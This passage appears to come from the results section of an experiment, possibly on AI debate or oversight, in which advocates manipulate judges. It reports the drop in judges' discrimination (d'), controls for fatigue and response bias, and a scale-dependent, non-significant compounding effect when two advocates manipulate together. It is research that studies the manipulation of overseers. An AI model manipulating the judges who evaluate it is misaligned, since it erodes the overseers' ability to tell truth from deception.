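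Confusion fits the results better than the other explanations for the fall in d'. Judges also answered 1,000 unrelated reasoning questions in each group, and got 850 right with no manipulation and 842 with both advocates manipulating. The 90% interval for the loss, −2.3 to 3.9 percentage points, is inside the planned bounds of 5 points, so general tiredness is an unlikely explanation. Response bias (c) rose by .03, with a 90% interval from −.06 to .11, so judges didn't become much more sceptical or trusting on average. A model that gives each judge a separate c shows nearly the same fall in d', so pooling judges with different leans doesn't explain the fall.

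The compounding result could mislead because its direction depends on the scale. Separately, the advocates raised 1/d'² by .24 and .26, and together they raised it by .75, which is 50% more than the sum. But in d' the contrast is −.18 (95% interval −.46 to .11), which suggests less harm than the sum. An experimenter who chose the scale after seeing the data could have argued for either. Neither result is significant, and on the planned scale the data can't show that there was compounding or rule out an important amount of it. The experiment would need about 630 judges in each group, instead of 200, to have an 80% chance of detecting compounding of .25.
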